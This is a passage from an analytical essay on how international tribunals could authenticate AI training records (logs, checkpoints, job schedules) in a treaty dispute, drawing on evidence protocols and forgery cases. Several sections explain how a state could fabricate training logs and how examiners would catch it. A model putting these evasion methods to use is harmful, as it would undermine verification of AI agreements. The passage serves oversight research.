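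Judges can also be misled by probabilities. Suppose a lawyer tells the court that one of 60 re-runs failed and that an honest segment fails less than half a percent of the time. A false alarm is not unusual over 60 re-runs, so a judge who took the one failure as strong evidence could find a breach where there was none.

Members of the International Court of Justice have made the same objection. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina accused Uruguay of allowing a mill to pollute the river between them, and each side filed long scientific studies. Several of the scientists addressed the Court as counsel, so the other side could not cross-examine them. The Court said it would have preferred to hear them as expert witnesses. In a joint dissent, Judges Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma wrote that the Court could not adequately assess complex scientific evidence on its own and should have appointed experts.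 They also criticized the practice of consulting experts in private, because the parties never see the advice and cannot correct it.

The usual reply is that experts and cross-examination exist to help judges weigh technical evidence. Judges regularly decide cases about surgery, bridge failures and accounting fraud without training in those fields. They listen to specialists explain the evidence, watch the other side question them, and ask for help with anything still unclear.

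The Court had more success with this method in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Australia argued that Japan's research program was really commercial whaling. The judges asked whether the program's design was reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and in particular whether Japan could explain the number of whales it planned to kill. They did not try to settle what counts as good whale science. Lawyers cross-examined the scientific experts, and Japan's expert expressed reservations about part of the plan. The Court concluded that Japan had not adequately justified its sample sizes and ruled against it.

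Judges could approach a training log in the same way, without working through the mathematics of an optimizer. They could ask State B's chief engineer why the token counter reset on 9 May, ask the opposing expert whether that explanation fits the checkpoints, and direct a court-appointed expert to re-run the disputed part of the training run. If the developer had used the rounding method that Srivastava and colleagues tested, comparing hashes could narrow the disagreement to a single segment, leaving a question that a careful non-specialist can decide.

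The reply is fairly convincing, but the courts would have to change how they take evidence. The International Court of Justice still decides most cases on documents. In nearly three weeks of hearings on Myanmar in January 2026, it heard four witnesses and one expert, according to the IIMM's *ICJ* page. A dispute over training records might need a dozen specialists and several weeks for their evidence alone.

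Suitable experts would also be hard to find. Few people have run training on 20,000 chips, and most of them work for a few companies, often in the states that might be parties to the dispute. A tribunal could look for people in universities, national laboratories or companies from third countries, and could appoint two or three so that one person's loyalties mattered less.

Cross-examination also depends on what the questioner has been able to study. If only State B's expert has seen the weights and the data, State A's lawyers can test that expert's reasoning but not the facts behind it. If State B has deleted the checkpoints on either side of 9 May, even the Court's expert will have nothing to re-run.

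## Fixed authentication standards and the Berkeley Protocol

On one view, a digital record should carry full weight only if the people who handled it met requirements that everyone knew in advance, such as hashing the file on the day they acquired it and recording who has held it since. If states published such a standard before a training run, an engineer in 2027 could look up which checkpoints to keep. Without one, the engineer would have to guess what judges who weigh evidence freely in 2037 will find persuasive.

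Timing is a large part of the argument for fixed standards. Developers delete most checkpoints to save space, and job schedulers often purge old entries automatically. An honest developer may therefore have discarded the relevant records before a court explains what evidence it wanted.

States can also agree on a standard before they know who will accuse whom. An accuser would want strict requirements and a defendant would want requirements it can meet, but while the standard is being drafted, any state could later be either. Once a case has begun, both sides will know whom a proposed test favors, and almost any test will favor one of them.

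Fixed requirements would give judges something to check without an expert. Few judges can tell whether a loss curve is genuine, but any of them can see that two hashes differ or that a custody record has a three-week gap. Judges currently have little guidance. Opinio Juris' *Using the Leiden Guidelines to Address Key Issues in Digitally Derived Evidence* (2022) argued that courts treat digital evidence inconsistently at best, and at worst have no useful guidance.

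Mistakes with digital evidence can make a whole trial unfair, as the European Court of Human Rights found in *Ciorap v. Moldova (No. 5)*. According to the Asser Institute's *Assessment of digital evidence*, the domestic courts had never obtained the original video of an alleged beating and had used an incomplete, possibly manipulated copy. A rule requiring the original, or an explanation of its absence, would have exposed the problem early.

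A fixed authentication standard need not require courts to exclude records that fail to meet it. The Council of Europe's *Electronic Evidence* guidelines advise courts not to refuse evidence merely because it is electronic, and in principle not to reject it merely because it lacks a secure electronic signature. A standard can follow that advice if it affects only the weight a court gives a record.

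### What the Berkeley Protocol asks of investigators

The best-known set of requirements is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), from the United Nations' human rights office (OHCHR) and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center. Work began in 2009, when the Berkeley center brought together lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists, and eventually included more than 150 consultations with experts. The two institutions modeled the protocol on earlier UN manuals for investigating suspicious deaths and documenting torture.

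The Berkeley Protocol is guidance that no court has to apply. It is meant for investigators with very different powers and budgets, so it sets out principles and does not recommend particular software. The Protocol warns that poor collection methods can reduce the weight judges give to evidence, even in courts that admit nearly all of it.

Suppose an investigator finds a video of a killing on social media. For use in court, the Protocol calls for at least the web address, the page's source code, and a capture of the full page with the date and time. It is also good practice to collect the video file, any comments that help explain it, and its metadata, such as who uploaded it and when. The investigator also records their name, the internet address of the computer they used, and the time from a synchronized clock. They should save the file in its original format and note anything the download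 changed.

The investigator hashes the material when collecting it, using whichever hash function experts currently accept. For a package of many files, the Protocol's collection form has space for a list of hashes and a hash of that list, so one short string covers the whole package.

After that, nobody should touch the evidentiary copy. Analysts work on separate copies, and investigators document the chain of custody. The Protocol repeats computer specialists' usual advice to keep at least three copies, on two types of storage, with one in a different place. Disks decay, so archivists should periodically rehash random samples. They should also move the files before the hardware that reads them becomes obsolete.

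Verification covers the source, the file and the content. Investigators try to find out who made a video, whether that person has ties to one of the parties, and whether their other posts fit the story. They should describe the earliest copy they find only as the "first copy found online", since somebody may have shared an earlier one privately. They examine the file for signs of editing. Then they compare what the video shows with facts they can establish independently, for example by matching buildings to a map or estimating the time of day from the length of shadows.

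The final report should describe the methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. It should disclose gaps in the data and anything that helps the accused. The head of the investigation may have to defend the report in the witness box.

### The Leiden Guidelines and the e-Court Protocol

The *Leiden Guidelines on the Use of Digitally Derived Evidence* (2022) are based on selected judgments and case documents of international criminal courts, up to December 2021. They show how judges have reacted to digital evidence, so a prosecutor can prepare for the objections that earlier courts took seriously.

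However, the Guidelines are drawn from judgments, so they can't set a stricter standard than the judges applied, and in the Al Mahdi case nobody disputed the videos. The Guidelines carry a disclaimer that they are neither comprehensive nor a statement of current best practice.

Parties at the International Criminal Court must follow its *Unified Technical protocol ("E‐court Protocol")*. The May 2023 version covers file formats, numbering and the details that accompany each item. The party that collected an electronic file must preserve the original and, where applicable, the disk or other device that held it. The fields in the 2020 version include the item's date, type, title, author and recipient.

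These fields help a court find a document, but they would do little to authenticate a training log. The main date is supposed to show when a document came into existence. For most electronic files, the e-Court Protocol takes it from the "date last modified" property, which for a log could be the day the run ended, the day an engineer edited it, or any date the engineer chose to set.

The format rules would also need rewriting. The e-Court Protocol recommends a maximum of 700 megabytes for a video file. One of State B's full checkpoints, split into files of that size, would make 8,000 files. Parties must also convert electronic files they intend to use in the courtroom to a standard format, which is page images or PDFs for documents. At 500 numbers a page, the weights of State B's model would fill 800 million pages.

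### Quick's proposal

In *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC* (July 2026), James Quick argued that the court had modernized its intake of evidence faster than its methods of authenticating it. By October 2024 the prosecution's online portal, OTPLink, had received 74,803 submissions containing more than 400,000 files. The prosecution also has AI tools that translate, transcribe and look for patterns, but they do not show whether a file is genuine. Quick thought broad judicial discretion made sense when evidence was scarce, but that there is now far too much evidence and much of it is easy to fake.

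Quick proposes an acquisition log for every item, giving the source device, the date and time, the tools, the investigator's identity and a SHA-256 hash. A custody record, protected by a hash chain, would list everyone who opened the file and what they did. The court would label each file as an original, a documented derivative, a known edit or a platform-compressed copy. It would also score how complete the documentation was and give more weight to files with fuller documentation. An investigator who could not do all this, in a war zone for instance, would explain why and describe how the file reached the court.

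According to Quick, judges could demand much of this already, because Article 69(4) lets them consider probative value, and a file that nobody can authenticate has none. Without a file's hash and acquisition log, the defense also has little chance of challenging it. But Quick prefers explicit, binding rules, with the Berkeley Protocol as the baseline.

Quick says the most serious objection to strict standards is that they would shut out victims and small organizations that document atrocities without forensic training. Quick answers that the rules would affect the weight of evidence, not its admissibility, so a phone video without metadata could still be admitted. That is a good answer, but it conflicts with Quick's reading of Article 69(4), under which a video with no metadata and no traceable history has no probative value. Judges who accepted that reading would have a reason to exclude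 the video.

A documentation score also measures paperwork, and in a dispute over AI training the forger may have the better paperwork. State B could present a false log with a flawless record of how it was acquired, while an engineer who copied the true log onto a disk before fleeing the country would have no such record. Under Quick's allowance for circumstances, judges could expect full documentation from a state with thousands of engineers and accept a plausible explanation from the defector. They would have to consider what each party could reasonably have documented instead of simply ranking the files by score.

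Another objection is that the court and its partners may lack the money and staff. In reply, Quick argues that they should build capacity and not put off reform indefinitely, but gives no estimate of the cost. The computing would cost little, since the fastest machine in the model-signing tests described earlier could hash all 400,000 files in under five hours if they averaged 50 megabytes. The main expense is paying people to trace custody and write reports. The Duterte judges had that sort of burden in mind when they refused to require an expert report for every digital item. Under an AI treaty, developers that already spend heavily on their clusters would bear most of the cost, so the objection is much weaker there.

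Finally, software that detects deepfakes (convincing images or videos made with AI) is unreliable, and a rule that depended on it could mislead judges. Quick agrees, and would require investigators to document their tools and methods without treating any tool as decisive. This seems right but incomplete, because a judge who knows which tool an expert used still does not know how often it is wrong. Elsewhere Quick praises the American *Daubert* test, which directs courts to consider a method's known error rate. The proposed standard could require experts to state that rate.

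Quick's proposal requires the acquisition log to contain a SHA-256 hash, a requirement that could become outdated. Quick's own example is the Flame malware, discovered in 2012, which exploited the weakness of the older MD5 function to forge digital signatures. The Berkeley Protocol instead directs investigators to whatever standard is current, which is wiser because states may take years to amend a treaty.

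### Checkpoints, logs and job schedules

The Berkeley Protocol was written for evidence such as web pages and videos, but most of its requirements have some equivalent for training records. Standards bodies have adapted custody rules to unusual evidence before. *Digital Chain of Custody for CBRNE Evidence* (2024), a European technical specification from CEN, lists what to record about the custody, transfer and status of evidence of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. An AI treaty could include a similar specification as an annex.

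| | Checkpoint | Training log | Scheduler database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Every file the machines saved at that step, including the optimizer's state | Raw files from each machine, with crashes and repeated steps left in | The database files and the database's own record of changes |
| Derivative | The weights alone, or a version rounded for release | A graph or a cleaned-up spreadsheet | A report on selected jobs |
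| Metadata that matter | Step number, position in the data, state of the random number generator, software version, chip type | Run identifier, settings, software version, restarts, source of the clock time | Accounts, machines, start and end times, exit codes, rules for purging old jobs |
| Time to copy at 10 gigabits per second | About 75 minutes | Under a second | Under a second |

The original of a phone video is one file on one phone, but a large checkpoint may consist of thousands of files, because many machines each save part of the model. A treaty should define a complete checkpoint as everything the software needs to resume training exactly, and require the developer to label anything less as a derivative.

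A scheduler database changes whenever a job starts or finishes, so its original can only be its state at a particular moment. The database's record of changes is also worth collecting, since it may show, for example, that somebody deleted the records of 40 jobs the night before inspectors arrived. An administrator with full access could alter the record of changes too, but might overlook it.

An inspector or court-appointed expert should make the copies of the records, because if State B's engineers made them, the acquisition log would be just another statement by State B. One of State B's engineers should be present to operate the storage system, and both people should sign the log. Forensic examiners normally connect a suspect's disk through a device that prevents them from writing to it, but they can't do that with a storage system spread over hundreds of disks that other jobs are using.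 The nearest equivalent is a read-only snapshot, in which the storage software freezes a view of every file at one instant. The inspector still has to trust State B's storage software to show every file.

**Copying and hashing.** For a full checkpoint, the inspector could cut the files into 1-gigabyte pieces, hash each of the 5,600 pieces, and then hash the list of hashes, much as the Berkeley collection form provides. If a disk error damages one piece during copying, only that piece's hash will fail to match, and the inspector can copy it again. The two states need to agree beforehand on the size and order of the pieces, because a difference in either would produce different lists even from identical files.

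The inspector's own machine has to hash the data as they arrive. If the hash comes from State B's computer instead, the inspector cannot know which file it was computed from.

A hundred full checkpoints would take just over five days to copy over the same connection, and a thousand would take 52 days. Inspectors might do better to hash every checkpoint on site, using several machines in parallel, and copy only a random sample. The three-copy rule would also be expensive to follow, because three sets of a hundred full checkpoints come to almost 1.7 petabytes. State B would object strongly to keeping one set in another country.

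Among the smaller records, two exports of the same scheduler database can have different hashes because the software listed the rows in a different order or printed the export time at the top. Opposing experts could waste weeks on such a mismatch, so the annex should name the exact export format and sorting order.

An administrator can change a file's date with a single command. The Berkeley Protocol has investigators synchronize their own clocks, but the relevant clocks here belong to State B. A video sometimes shows a shadow or a damaged building that helps date it, but a checkpoint contains very little evidence of its own date. If the model can describe in detail an election held in March 2027, its training must have continued after the election. That gives an earliest date for the end of training, but nothing in the weights gives a latest one.

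**Verification.** State B fails the Berkeley Protocol's test of source independence because it is a party to the case. But experts can verify the content of training records better than that of videos, because they can re-run a segment of the training. Their report should give the software versions, chips and tolerance they used, so that the other side's experts can repeat the work. It should also list every checkpoint that State B says it deleted.

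### The years before anyone takes custody

The Berkeley Protocol covers open source information, which any member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorized access. Training records are closed source information, which investigators obtain through legal process or because the owner hands it over. Almost every safeguard in the Protocol is therefore weaker when applied to training records.

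When an investigator saves a bystander's video within days of a killing, the people with the strongest motive to doctor it have usually never controlled that copy.

State B's run ends in 2027, inspectors arrive in 2029, and the hearing takes place in 2037. From 2029 onward the custody record could be perfect, with a hash at every handover, three copies and regular checks for decay. But it would cover only eight of the ten years, leaving out the first two, when State B had sole control of the files and a strong motive to change them.

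The Protocol's preservation rules cover an item only from the time it is collected. In those rules, "authenticity" means being able to show that the item has not changed since then, and a footnote warns that lawyers use the word differently. For State B's records, this means only integrity from 2029, which a log forged in 2028 would also have.

Outsiders who collect public material also decide what to look for. The Protocol advises them to collect only what is relevant, and generally favors selecting items individually over automated bulk collection, partly to protect privacy. This is sensible for social media, but in a training case it would help State B hide a job, because inspectors need to search the whole schedule, just as the Ayyash investigators needed nearly all of Lebanon's mobile phone records.

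The Berkeley rules would be more useful if a treaty applied them to the developer from the first day of the run. The Protocol warns investigating organizations against deleting data without logging what they deleted, who deleted it, when and why. A developer could keep the same kind of log for its checkpoints. It could also hash each checkpoint as the software saves it, preserve raw logs alongside the graphs, and record every change to the scheduler's purge settings. State B could still rewrite all of these records in 2028 unless someone else held the hashes, so such a standard depends on sealing at the source.

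A fixed standard for AI records also depends on a treaty, because developers would have to be required to hash their checkpoints at the time of training. The International Criminal Court could tell its prosecutor to file an acquisition log with every video, since the prosecutor does the collecting. But if a developer didn't hash its checkpoints in 2027, a court order in 2037 can't fix that. For runs that finished before the rules existed, judges would have to weigh the evidence freely and rely on whatever experts can still re-run.

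The drafters would also have to decide what happens to a state that ignores the standard. Under Quick's scheme, a poorly documented record loses weight, which penalizes a prosecutor who needs the record to win. But State A has the burden of proof, so State B may not need its records, and a developer that kept none could leave State A with little evidence. To avoid rewarding this, the treaty would have to make failure to keep the required records a breach in itself.

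## Whether fabricated records would be detected

People who want training records sealed during the run assume that a state could otherwise fabricate them afterwards and be believed. People who would let judges weigh the evidence freely are more confident that the judges would notice, with help from the opposing party. International courts have rarely faced large-scale forgery. The fullest account of how such a forgery was discovered is in the case file of Qatar v. Bahrain at the International Court of Justice.

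### Eighty-two documents from Qatar's archive

Qatar and Bahrain both claimed the Hawar Islands in the Gulf and Zubarah, a district on the Qatari peninsula. Britain had decided in 1939 that the islands belonged to Bahrain. Qatar took the dispute to the International Court of Justice in 1991. On 30 September 1996, it filed its main written argument, along with 81 letters, maps and judgments that Bahrain said it had never seen. According to these papers, Ottoman officials and neighboring rulers had long recognized the islands as Qatari, and Charles Belgrave, the British adviser to Bahrain's ruler, had faked evidence before the 1939 decision.

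In a letter to the Court's president on 25 September 1997, the State of Bahrain (1997) called all 81 documents forgeries. Its experts had searched other archives for traces of them, checked them for historical mistakes, and examined the handwriting, seals, ink and paper.

Researchers spent almost nine months searching twelve archives in seven countries and found no trace of any of the 81 letters. Most had supposedly passed between people outside Qatar, so copies or ledger entries should have survived in places like London, Istanbul or Abu Dhabi. Qatar's historians replied that some Ottoman archives had suffered losses in the First World War, and that the catalogues of the main one in Istanbul covered only a third of it. Those gaps would explain one missing letter well, but not 81. Even if each genuine letter had a 90 percent chance of leaving no trace, independently of the others, the chance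 that all 81 would leave none is only about 1 in 5,000.

The historical mistakes were more damaging. Five letters were to or from people who had died before the letters were dated. The supposed author of a 1937 letter was still alive, said he had not written it, and would have been ten years old at the time. Fourteen letters between senior Ottoman officials were in Arabic instead of Ottoman Turkish. Twelve documents involved the "Vali of Hasa", a governor's post that never existed.

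The physical examination produced the most vivid evidence. Two letters dated 1870 and 1873 fitted together along a torn edge, and on the back was a single line of Turkish from an old certificate promoting a telegraph official, which someone had torn up for its old paper. Later, one of Bahrain's examiners, Peter Tytell, saw boxed sealing-wax kits in a gift shop window in The Hague. Their floral seals matched impressions on several of the Ottoman documents. The English manufacturer said it had designed the seals itself. Bahrain's letters give two different dates for the seals, the early 1980s and 1990–91, but both are about a century too late for the documents. Britain's heraldic authority, the College of Arms, also identified a Royal Air Force pilot's badge on a paper dated 1867, although the force was not founded until 1918.

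The handwriting evidence was weaker. Bahrain's examiners thought it highly likely that all the documents came from one source, while two of Qatar's experts counted 57 different writers.

Bahrain needed the originals for much of this work, and getting them took months. On 29 May 1997 it asked for them by 1 July. Qatar raised conditions and questions, and delivered 74 of the 81 on 29 August and another in September. It never found the remaining six.

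Qatar at first defended the documents. It called the accusation a challenge to its good faith, sent the Court 75 replacement copies with new translations, and relied on the documents again in its next written argument. That argument also added an 82nd document, a pair of maps dated 1876 and 1883 with a seal dated 1926.

The Court then ordered Qatar to report on the authenticity of every document. Qatar's *Interim Report on the Question of the Authenticity of the 82 Documents* (1998) explained that Qatar had acquired the papers from 15 sellers and donors between 1989 and 1993. Before using them, Qatar had sent a sample to a German forensic expert, Walter Koch, who found no reason to doubt the age of the paper and ink. The paper may well have passed because much of it was old.

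One pair of Qatar's new experts concluded that the 75 originals they examined were authentic, while the other pair found faults in 77 of the 79 documents they saw. Exactly two years after filing the first 81 documents, Qatar said it was not qualified to choose between the two pairs and would disregard all 82. It later expressed regret but never accepted that the documents were forged.

The International Court of Justice closed the matter with its 1999 order in *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain*. The Court recorded Qatar's decision and barred both sides from relying on the documents in their next written arguments, but did not rule on whether anyone had forged them. Bahrain had asked for a separate hearing and a commission of experts, and had offered to pay for the commission, but the Court ordered neither.

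According to the International Court of Justice's overview of the case, the judges in 2001 gave Bahrain the Hawar Islands, because the British decision of 1939 was binding, and gave Qatar Zubarah. The judgment describes the affair of the disputed documents only briefly. Yves Fortier, whom Bahrain had appointed to the bench for this case, argued in *Separate opinion of Judge Fortier* (2001) that the Court had a duty to do more than recount the affair. He pointed out that Qatar had replaced its original argument for the islands with a new one once it could no longer rely on the documents, and never explained why it had not made that argument before.

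A state thinking of forging a training log would find the outcome fairly encouraging. Qatar lost the use of its documents and some credibility, but the Court imposed no penalty, and Qatar still won part of its case. Bahrain, rather than the judges, discovered the problem, because it had its own archives, access to other countries' archives, a year to work and plenty of money. State A may have the money, but State B would own most of the archives.

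### Uranium letters and mining licenses

In early 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency received papers from the United States that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake* reported that on 7 March the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council the papers were "not authentic".

The agency had compared the papers' format, contents and signatures with letters from Niger's government, according to the American broadcaster VOA. One letter was dated October 2000 but written on the stationery of a military government from the 1980s. It bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office 14 years earlier, sources told CNN (2003).

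Investigators needed only a few weeks and a set of genuine letters to establish that the papers about Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forged. The CIA's memo *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (11 March 2003) did not dispute the finding and noted that the United States had expressed concern about the papers when it handed them over. The invasion of Iraq began nine days after the memo. Exposing a forgery does not necessarily change what governments do, which is one reason to want a tribunal whose decisions bind them.

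Forgery decided one investment arbitration, a type of case in which companies sue states under treaties. Churchill Mining, a British company, and an Australian partner sued Indonesia after a local official cancelled the licenses for their coal project on Borneo. Indonesia replied that 34 licenses and related documents were forgeries. A tribunal under the rules of ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes, ruled on the case in December 2016.

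Its reasoning rested mainly on the signatures. One official's signatures on several licenses were identical. Nobody signs exactly the same way twice, so a machine or stamp must have produced them, but officials at that level signed such papers by hand. The same technique appeared on documents from three levels of government. Two of the licenses also existed in three versions. In one version, somebody had pasted in a signature from an earlier license, and the pasted block cut off part of the text beneath it.

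In the Churchill Mining arbitration, the tribunal put the burden of proving forgery on Indonesia. It applied the balance of probabilities but asked for more persuasive evidence where an allegation was implausible. Indonesia did not have to prove a motive. The tribunal did not identify the forger with certainty, though the evidence pointed to the companies' local partner. IISD's *Churchill Mining v. Indonesia* (2018) reports that the tribunal found the investors willfully blind, rejected all their claims and ordered them to pay nearly $9.5 million in costs and fees. This approach would suit a dispute over training records, because a tribunal could reject a log as false without deciding who altered it.

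These cases can't show how often forgery succeeds, because a forgery that everyone believed would not be on the list. The forgers also seem to have been outsiders to the offices whose papers they imitated. State B should do much better, because it would be imitating its own records and would have its own engineers, its own software and genuine logs from other runs to copy.

### What examiners would look for in a training log

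Training software normally records which versions of its components it is using, and an examiner can check when those versions were released. If a log from March 2027 lists a version that came out in August 2028, somebody wrote that entry later. Error messages and default settings also change over time, and public software projects keep dated histories of these changes that State B does not control. A developer that writes its own training software has no such outside history, so the examiner would need its internal code archive, which State B could also have altered.

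A single anachronism can have an innocent explanation. An engineer might have opened an old log with a newer program and saved it again, which added the newer version number. Qatar made a similar argument when it suggested that a dealer had stamped extra seals on genuine papers to raise the price. Such an explanation is easier to test for a log than for a paper document, because the raw files from each machine should still have the old version number.

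Some timestamps are impossible. In most of central Europe, for example, clocks will jump from 2:00 to 3:00 a.m. on 28 March 2027, so an entry at 2:30 that morning in a log kept in local time would need explaining.

Examiners can use arithmetic to find less obvious problems. State B's declared run took 8.4 × 10^25 operations on 20,000 chips. If it lasted 120 days, each chip averaged about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. If each chip's maximum is 10^15, that is 40 percent of capacity, which is ordinary for a large run.

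Suppose the real run used twice as many tokens and lasted 240 days. If State B halved the token counts but kept the true dates, its log would imply the chips worked at only 20 percent of capacity for eight months. If it also shortened the recorded run by 120 days, it would have to account for what the cluster did in that time. Neither problem proves a breach, because slow networks and badly written software do waste capacity. But State B's explanation would have to fit the recorded duration of every step.

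**Failures and restarts.** Meta's figures for Llama 3 work out to roughly one interruption per 2,000 chips per day. At that rate, State B's cluster would have had more than 1,100 interruptions in 120 days. A log showing only 30 would be suspicious, though chips may become more reliable by 2027. People who invent random events also tend to space them too evenly. If independent failures average two and a half hours apart, nearly one gap in ten should be shorter than 15 minutes.

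The steps that the software repeats after a restart are more revealing. Their losses should match the earlier ones very closely if the software reads the same data in the same order, but should differ if the engineers chose to skip some data. An examiner can check hundreds of restarts in this way. An examiner can also look for matches that should not exist, in a test similar to the one in the mining case. Two stretches of training on different data should never show the same pattern of noise, and if they do, somebody probably copied one from the other.

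**Missing traces.** A genuine training run leaves traces outside its training records. Alerts wake engineers at night, and engineers discuss jumps in the loss in chat channels, order replacement parts and write incident reports. Meta published the logbook of a language model it trained in 2021 and 2022, much of which describes hardware failures and attempts to restart the run. If State B's log shows a crash on 9 May that nobody mentioned anywhere else, the examiner would ask why. Most of these traces also belong to State B, so their value depends on whether any are in systems outside its control.

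An examiner would learn the most by asking for these materials early and without much warning. Bahrain waited three months for most of the originals, but Qatar could not use the delay to turn modern seals into old ones. A party could write a new set of chat messages in that time. A tribunal could reduce this risk by having an inspector hash everything on State B's systems on the day it orders disclosure, before the parties argue about what State B must hand over.

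### No paper and no ink

Digital files lack the torn edges and signs of age that can help expose a forged paper document. A log that an engineer wrote this morning can be identical to one that the training software wrote in 2027. Investigators can sometimes recover deleted fragments from a disk, or find that the storage system's records conflict with a file's date. But State B owns the disks, so it can copy the files to new ones and destroy the old ones. It would have an innocent reason to do so, because disks wear out.

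Asking for the original is also a much weaker test for digital logs than for paper documents. Qatar did not try to forge the six missing originals once Bahrain's experts knew what to look for, and may not have been able to. But State B could fabricate a "raw" log on request, and nobody could tell from the file alone that it was new.

Having no paper and ink to examine is a real loss, but examining them didn't settle whether the documents in Qatar's case were genuine. Experts working for the same government examined the same originals and reached opposite conclusions. The most convincing flaws, such as letters dated after their supposed authors had died, were in the content, and an examiner could have found them in a photocopy or a scan.

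Re-running the training can partly make up for the lack of paper and ink to examine, although Proof-of-Learning histories forged with little compute have passed loose versions of this test. Re-running also requires the checkpoints, so if State B says it deleted them, examiners have only the text and numbers in the log.

### Whether AI makes false logs cheaper

AI tools probably make it cheaper to fabricate the written parts of a record. Whoever forged Qatar's documents apparently couldn't write Ottoman Turkish and didn't know when several of the supposed correspondents had died. A language model could have helped with both. It could also write months' worth of believable messages between engineers, which would once have taken a team who understood the work and could keep a secret. State B would then need fewer accomplices, any of whom might defect, and that may matter more to it than the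 money it saves.

The numbers in a log have always been easy to invent, since any programmer can generate a noisy curve that slopes downward. The made-up training that fooled Nguyen and colleagues' statistical detectors did not require advanced AI. No published experiment seems to have tested whether experts can distinguish a genuine frontier training log from one invented by an AI system, so nobody can give a reliable error rate for people or software.

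AI does much less to reduce the cost of forging checkpoints that would survive strict re-running.

Examiners can use the same tools. Bahrain employed a dozen experts for months to study 81 documents. Software can now check every line of a million-line log against release dates, clock changes and the arithmetic of the run, and search every message for contradictions. This helps State A more if it receives more material, because a forger who knows which files the examiner will see only has to make those files consistent with each other.

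A state could very likely fabricate a log that looks genuine on its own, but it would find it much harder to fabricate one that remained convincing if the tribunal requested raw files, internal messages and checkpoints without warning. A tribunal that accepted only a tidy spreadsheet and a witness statement would be easy to deceive.

### When a genuine record is called a fake

As people learn how easy it has become to fabricate records, true records also become easier to dismiss. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the advantage this gives liars the "liar's dividend". In a treaty case, State B would probably benefit from it. If an engineer fled with a copy of the real log, which shows 70 trillion tokens, State B could announce that a hostile intelligence service had made it with AI.

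The Iowa Supreme Court ruled on a claim of this type in *State v. Amyda* on 9 October 2026. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never found the device that recorded it and could not establish the file's history. The defense argued that the video could be a deepfake. The court upheld the video's use at trial (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). The victim had recognized her bedroom, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the defense had offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

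The decision concerned only whether a jury could see the video, which requires much less than proof that it is genuine. A draft Rule 901(c) for the American federal courts would set a stricter test for suspected AI fabrications. The party calling an item fake would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI had fabricated it. The other party would then have to show that the item was more likely genuine than not. The federal evidence rules committee discussed the draft in 2025 and decided to hold it in reserve.

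An international tribunal could use the same sequence even though it has no jury. State B would have to point to something wrong with the leaked log, such as a software version that its engineers never used, before State A had to answer. That seems fair because State B knows its own systems and has the records needed to expose a fake. The same rule would be less fair when State B offers an unsealed log in its own defense, because State B has shown State A so little that State A may have no specific flaw to point to. State A can still point to State B's motive and its two years of sole control, which is more than the bare possibility of a deepfake.

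Easy forgery weakens the leaked log as evidence more than it weakens State B's own log, which had little value as evidence to begin with. Suppose the leak, like an engineer's incriminating message, was once 100 times more likely to appear if State B had cheated than if it had not. If AI tools let outsiders fake leaks, and such leaks become ten times more common when State B is innocent, that ratio falls to about ten.

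Experts can restore much of the lost value if they have one of State B's checkpoints. The leaked log lists the loss at each step, often to several decimal places. An expert can load the checkpoint, run the model on the next batch of training data and compute the loss. If the computed losses match the logged ones, they identify the run, much as the tattoo identified the man in the video. An outsider who had never had access to the model could hardly have guessed one of those losses, let alone fifty.

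## Whether independent records can check one another

A leaked log that matches State B's own checkpoint is convincing because different parties held the two records. Judges who weigh evidence freely rely heavily on such agreement, and might accept an unsealed log if enough other records matched it. People who want records sealed reply that State B can make its log, checkpoints and job schedule match because it holds all three. The value of agreement therefore depends on who holds each record and how much work a forger would need to make it match the others.

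### The log and the checkpoints

A match between a logged loss and the loss recomputed from a checkpoint identifies the run, but it is much weaker evidence of the token count. If State B halved the recorded size of every batch, the loss on the declared half would typically differ from the logged loss by about a thousandth, by a rough calculation. An expert could detect that difference if the log had enough decimal places, but only at steps with a saved checkpoint. State B could use the same checkpoints to compute the losses on the declared halves and write them into the log before anyone asked.

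Experts can also compare the final loss with what a model of that size should reach on that much data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organization RAND, include this among the checks that could expose a faked training history. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula of this kind to more than 400 language models:

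L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For State B's 400 billion parameters, the formula predicts a loss of 1.802 after 35 trillion tokens and 1.791 after 70 trillion. The disputed predictions differ by about 0.01, as much as Srivastava and colleagues found between two types of chip when they fine-tuned GPT-2. The formula's constants also change with the data and the tokenizer, and State B's model is about 25 times the size of the largest model DeepMind used to fit them. Baker and colleagues warn that such trends are imprecise and may hold only in a limited range.

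This check could expose a very large lie. For a claimed 350 billion tokens, the predicted loss would be 1.98, and noise could not explain a logged loss of 1.79. Inspectors could make the check more precise by training small models on State B's data and refitting the constants, but their forecast for the full model would have to be accurate to well under 1 percent.

### The schedule and the chips

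The job schedule doesn't depend on the model's arithmetic, so it provides a separate check on the log. Every restart in the log should coincide with one job ending and another beginning, and both records should show the same number of machines. If the schedule shows 20,000 chips working for 243 days and the log covers 122, State B has to explain what the chips did for the other four months.

Comparing training logs with the cluster's schedules is a weaker test if the developer runs the cluster itself, because one administrator may then be able to edit both records. No published experiment seems to have measured how often this comparison exposes a false account.

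The times of individual steps are harder to invent. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) collects reports of how real runs vary. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one poor component can slow an entire run. Overheated chips and congested network links cut the speed by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. Meta found that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day because of changes in temperature. A log of State B's run should have irregularities like these, and the slow periods should match the temperatures in the chip telemetry.

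Telemetry can also show whether the schedule describes the work correctly. An administrator can label a training job "customer service", but training loads a chip differently than answering questions does. Both run the model forward to make predictions, but training also runs it backward to work out corrections, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

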